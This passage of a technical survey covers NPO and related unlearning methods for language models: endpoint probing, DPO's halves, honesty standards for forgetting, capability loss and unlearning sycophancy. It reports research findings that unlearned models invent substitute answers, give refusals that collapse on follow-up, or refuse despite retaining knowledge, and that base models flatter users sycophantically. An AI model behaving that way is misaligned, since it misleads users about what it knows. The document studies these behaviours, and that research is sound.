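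This qualifies the result of the first NPO experiments, where the sample answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong. Both outcomes are consistent with Ren and Sutherland's analysis. If the model's next most likely response states a different fact, the answer will be wrong, but if it paraphrases the original answer, the fact will survive. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists the shift into paraphrases as a significant failure mode of NPO-based methods.

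To address this, Li and colleagues also suppress other outputs the model is likely to produce. One version spreads the penalty at each position over the unwanted token and the tokens the model currently considers most likely. The other samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. With a retain loss, the second version raised the combined score for forgetting and utility on this task from 0.58 to 0.61 for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.64 for the retrained model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, NPO scored 0.63 and the new method scored 0.64. These improvements are small, but paraphrases can make such measures misleading. The new methods also did better when a language model judged the answers.

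### Endpoint probing

Ren and Sutherland's proof covers one update, but an NPO run consists of dozens. The model's most likely alternative to the forgotten answer could change during the run, so that successive updates push the model in different directions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a method they call endpoint probing in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*.

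They first train a model to the end and record its answers to a set of prompts. These answers are the endpoints. They then go back to the checkpoints saved during training and ask whether an update at each one would have made the endpoints more likely. The endpoint loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the recorded answers:

L_end = −(average of log π_θ(final answer | prompt))

If L is the loss used in training, the score at a checkpoint is the inner product of two gradients:

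δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

A training step with learning rate η lowers L_end by roughly ηδ, so the step moves the model towards its eventual answers if the score is positive and away from them if it is negative.

In the four-response example, suppose training suppresses A and the final answer is B. The gradients with respect to the four scores are (0.7, −0.8, 0.09, 0.01) for the endpoint loss and (0.3, −0.2, −0.09, −0.01) for the training loss, and their dot product gives δ = 0.36. The actual update raised B's log probability by 0.34. If the final answer were D, δ would be 0.17.

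Gradients add, so the score of a two-part loss is the sum of the parts' scores. This lets researchers examine the chosen and rejected halves of DPO separately, at the same checkpoint of the same run. Tracking probabilities can't separate them, because both halves contribute to each change in probability. In a check on DPO and PPO runs, the scores matched the real effect of a single step almost perfectly.

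For NPO, Wang and colleagues used TOFU's 5% task with the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. They set β to 0.1, left out the retain loss, and trained for 70 updates, saving a checkpoint every 10. The endpoints were the final model's answers to reworded versions of the forget questions. The score was positive at every checkpoint for both models, so NPO steadily pushed the models towards the answers they ended up giving, even though those answers do not appear in its training data.

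The positive scores are partly built into the method. A final model normally gives its own answers a higher probability than the starting model did, so most scores would be positive in any steady run. In the experiment, they also never turned negative during training. That wasn't inevitable, since the scores for PPO were close to zero and slightly negative. On the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the angle between the two gradients widened until they were nearly perpendicular, so the push had weakened by the end, and a longer run might lose its direction. The scores also don't measure the quality of the final answers, since a model moving steadily towards a paraphrase or gibberish would score just as well.

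### The negative half of DPO behaves differently

NPO is the rejected half of DPO trained alone. Wang and colleagues found that this half mostly doesn't have the same effect inside DPO. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and tested them with two kinds of prompt. On unused UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen half drove Pythia towards its final answers, while the rejected half had no clear effect of this kind.

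On prompts from a different dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, the chosen half at first pushed towards the final answers and the rejected half pushed against them. The two later swapped roles, between steps 120 and 150 in the Qwen run. The same switch occurred when the model wrote new pairs throughout training, so it doesn't come from using a fixed dataset.

A half that pushes against the final answers can still be useful. Removing the rejected half early in training, or the chosen half late, lowered the models' win rates. Wang and colleagues think each half restrains the other during these phases, as a regulariser would. They then built a version of DPO that starts with more weight on the chosen half and gradually shifts it to the rejected half. On AlpacaEval, Qwen's win rate against its supervised fine-tuned starting model rose from 72% to between 84% and 88% under several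 such schedules. These figures are not corrected for answer length, which can inflate win rates considerably.

NPO leaves out DPO's preferred responses, so nothing restrains it except a retain loss, if the developer adds one. Its steady push towards an unspecified target is therefore evidence of what negative examples do when used alone, but only weak evidence of what rejected responses do in preference training.

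### Honest forgetting

In May 2026, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, proposed a standard for what a model should do in place of the forgotten answer. An honest unlearned model keeps its other abilities, goes on expressing accurately what it still knows, and consistently admits that it doesn't know the forgotten material. They count three kinds of response as dishonest:

- The model confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge.
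- It invents a substitute.
- It admits ignorance once but gives an answer when someone rewords the question or asks again.

This standard conflicts with TOFU's, because the retrained model's fluent wrong answers would fail the honesty test. The better standard depends on the purpose. For someone asking about a withdrawn medicine, "I don't know" is better than an invented description. But when a person has asked for their data to be deleted, consistently refusing to answer questions about them could reveal that the developer had removed something.

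Gu and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, using biology questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO tended to answer open questions with repeated symbols. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget text towards a random direction. The model trained with RMU remained fluent but tended to make things up, and it openly refused only 1.4% of the questions, slightly fewer than the original model.

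On multiple-choice questions, the NPO model learned to avoid options A to D, where the correct answers had been. When the researchers added "I don't know" as option E, the model chose it very often, but it chose E about as often when the option read "I like the weather in California". In a second model, the rates were 71.0% for "I don't know" and 71.1% for the irrelevant sentence. When the researchers shuffled the option positions on Zephyr, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among five options. This is the squeezing effect at the level of single letters, and the model's extremely concentrated distribution over the first token is consistent with it.

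Training on refusals didn't produce honest forgetting either. IDK+AP made Zephyr refuse many open questions, but it still answered the multiple-choice versions with high accuracy, so it was refusing questions despite having the knowledge. After RMU, the same refusal training made the model refuse 63% of questions, but only 26% still counted as refusals after the researchers asked whether it was sure it didn't know.

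Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa, starts from an RMU model and records its internal activations as it refuses 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has. It then trains the model to produce similar activations on the forget text. The resulting model refused 61% of the time at first and 45% of the time after the follow-up question. Over a longer test of five rounds of questions, its refusal rate fell from 64% to 25%.

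Forgotten answers can also return after further training, which the honesty study didn't test.

### How far tuning explains the damage

The same study measured what the unlearned Zephyr models could still do. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, the number of general-knowledge questions they answered correctly, and how often they followed instructions.

| Method | MMLU | Correct answers | Instructions followed |
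|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| RMU | 57.5 | 1,597 | 98.4% |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 42.6 | 53 | 0% |

By these figures, NPO was hardly better than the older method it was meant to replace. The model still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, which only requires choosing among four options, but it had stopped producing usable answers. Two further variants of gradient ascent and NPO also got exactly 53 questions right. Any model whose output has broken down probably gets 53 under this scoring, so the score doesn't measure remaining knowledge.

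Gu and colleagues downloaded the NPO, SimNPO and RMU models from Hugging Face instead of training and tuning them for this comparison, so the zero for instruction-following describes one particular NPO model. Their results on a second model with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3 according to the table's caption, Qwen 3 according to the text) suggest that this score can vary widely. The NPO version of that model followed instructions 76.4% of the time and the SimNPO version 0.8%, whereas SimNPO scored higher than NPO on Zephyr. The NPO version also answered 519 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 39 for SimNPO and 1,720 for the model before unlearning.

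The loss on MMLU is harder to dismiss because drops of 13 to 15 points recur across several runs. When Li and colleagues ran the same biology and cybersecurity task on Zephyr with a retain loss, MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 44% under both NPO and SimNPO, but only to 55% under RMU. The SimNPO paper had reported almost the same figure for NPO. On the second model in the honesty study, NPO lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 50.6%. These runs may share settings, though, since researchers often reuse published configurations.

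Suppressing answers doesn't always cause this, however. Li and colleagues' method, which adds the model's own likely answers to the forget set, lowered biology accuracy to 26%, about the level of guessing, while keeping MMLU at 54%. Like NPO, it still trains against unwanted responses.

Their TOFU results also point to settings as part of the cause. This table shows the combined score for utility and fluency before unlearning and after NPO with a retain loss:

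| Llama model | Before | After forgetting 5% | After forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Larger models lost less on the 10% task, but size made no difference on the 5% task. Every model lost more on the 5% task than on the 10% task, even though it had half as many authors to forget. Forgetting fewer authors should be easier, so the choice of settings or stopping point probably explains much of the difference.

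The complete collapse on Zephyr looks like the result of bad tuning or overtraining. A moderate loss of general knowledge, however, seems typical of NPO on hazardous-knowledge tasks, where RMU has a better record.

### Unlearning a habit

Researchers have also used NPO to unlearn behaviours. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) used it against sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat the user's preferred answer. The forget set took little work to make. They added an instruction such as "You are a sycophantic assistant" to 400 prompts and recorded the model's replies. They then trained the model to make those replies less likely when given the original prompts without the instruction.

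The prompts were about language-technology research and politics. The test used another 29,651 questions on these subjects and on philosophy, which was not in the training data. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the user's stated opinion. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time on the first two subjects and 36% on philosophy.

| Model and method | Language technology | Politics | Philosophy | MMLU |
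|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 98.6% | 77.7% | 94.8% | 65.7 |
| NPO | 64.4% | 62.3% | 64.0% | 66.2 |
| SimNPO | 50.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 65.6 |
| p-NPO | 50.4% | 53.4% | 43.2% | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 96.2% | 79.5% | 97.1% | 74.2 |
| NPO | 89.3% | 80.4% | 95.8% | 74.2 |
| SimNPO | 74.0% | 75.6% | 87.9% | 74.1 |
| p-NPO | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.7% | 74.0 |

On Llama, plain NPO cut sycophancy by about a third on two subjects, including the one it had not trained on, with no loss on MMLU. On Qwen it did very little. DPO, one of the baselines, left Llama's sycophancy rate at 98.4% on language technology. The test scores which answer the model picks, so a model can't pass by agreeing with the user in different words, as it could if the test compared wording. But because the questions have no correct answers, a rate near 50% shows only that the answers no longer track the user's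 opinion, not that the model's judgment improved.

Sycophantic replies often open with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right!", and the first few tokens dominated the gradient. A model could therefore lower the loss by dropping the opening and keeping the agreement that followed. Ling and colleagues' own method, p-NPO, adds token weights to SimNPO's loss, with 0.05 for the first token, 0.1 for the next 14 and 1 for the rest. The weighting helped most on philosophy with Qwen. Elsewhere it changed SimNPO's rates by less than 1.5 points, so most of the gain over NPO came from SimNPO's loss.

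The evidence for the claim about creativity is mixed. A model trained to judge stories rated the unlearned Llama's writing above the original's in 69% of comparisons after NPO and 88% after p-NPO. But on a second writing test, also scored by an AI model, the score rose only from 40.2 to 42.6 with NPO and to 42.0 with p-NPO. On a test of listing unrelated words, it rose from 81.6 to 81.8 with NPO and to 82.5 with p-NPO. The unlearned models clearly write differently, but only the story comparisons showed a large improvement.

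The models kept far more of their general ability here than in the WMDP experiments. Llama and Qwen both scored slightly higher on school mathematics after NPO, and their instruction-following scores changed by less than one point. Unlearning a forget set of 400 replies in the model's own style probably requires a smaller change than removing a field of biology.

NPO's mild effect on a model can also be a disadvantage. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) wanted to train a small classifier to detect from a model's internal state when it is unsure, but they had only questions that the model answered easily. They therefore made a copy of the model unlearn easy science questions. Methods tied to a reference model changed the copy's confidence only modestly, so they used gradient ascent with a low learning rate and stopped it early. They trained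 the classifier on the copy and applied it to the original model, where it gave better-calibrated estimates on hard questions than a classifier trained without the unlearning step.
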